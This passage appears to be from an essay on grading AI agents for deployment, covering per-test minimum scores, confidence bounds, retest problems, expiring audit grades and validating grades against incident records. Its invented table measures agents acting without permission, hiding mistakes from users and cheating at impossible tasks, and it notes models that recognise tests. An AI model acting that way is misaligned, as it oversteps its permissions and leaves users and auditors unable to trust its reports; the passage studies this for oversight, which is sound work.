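One option is to publish several scores and set a minimum for each. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into full use, with stricter requirements for agents that work without human review. In the next table, each failure rate must be below 0.5 percent. The table also gives the uncertainty in each rate, using the rule of three for tests with no failures and its equivalent for tests with some.

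| Invented test | Failures | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without permission | 0 in 3,000 runs | 0.1% | Pass |
| Hides a mistake from the user | 4 in 3,000 runs | 0.3% | Pass |
| Cheats at an impossible task | 0 in 300 runs | 1.0% | Not enough evidence |

The model did not cheat in any of the 300 runs, but that is too few to show that it meets the standard. An average would hide this lack of evidence.

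Setting separate minimums also means that some sound models will fail by chance. If there are ten independent tests and a sound model has a 5 percent chance of failing each one, it will fail at least one about 40 percent of the time. Its developer would reasonably want a retest, but unlimited retests would eventually let bad models through.

The percentages in the table also account only for chance, and would be wrong if the model recognised the tests. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels instead address whether the company misled its auditors. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but that level and the one below it are not yet feasible.

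Grades could also expire. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance, monitor the rest automatically, and add reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Wisakanto and colleagues would reassess a model after, for example, a sudden rise in its ability to deceive. But if a full audit takes two months and the developer makes a major change every month, a grade that expires with each major change will never be current.

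Minimums, uncertainty ranges and expiry dates make a grade less misleading, but only a comparison with later incidents can show whether the grade predicts them. Suppose agents with a top grade commit one serious violation per 100,000 tasks and agents with a middling grade commit two. Researchers would need records of about 2.4 million tasks from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Popular products could log that many tasks quickly, so a calibrated scale for common failures is a realistic goal.

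Developers would have to share their records, and the comparison would have to cover similar tasks. Both groups would also need the same monitoring, because a company that monitors more closely finds more violations, as airlines with good reporting do. Even then, the results would be weak evidence about catastrophes, which are too rare to count and may have different causes from everyday violations.
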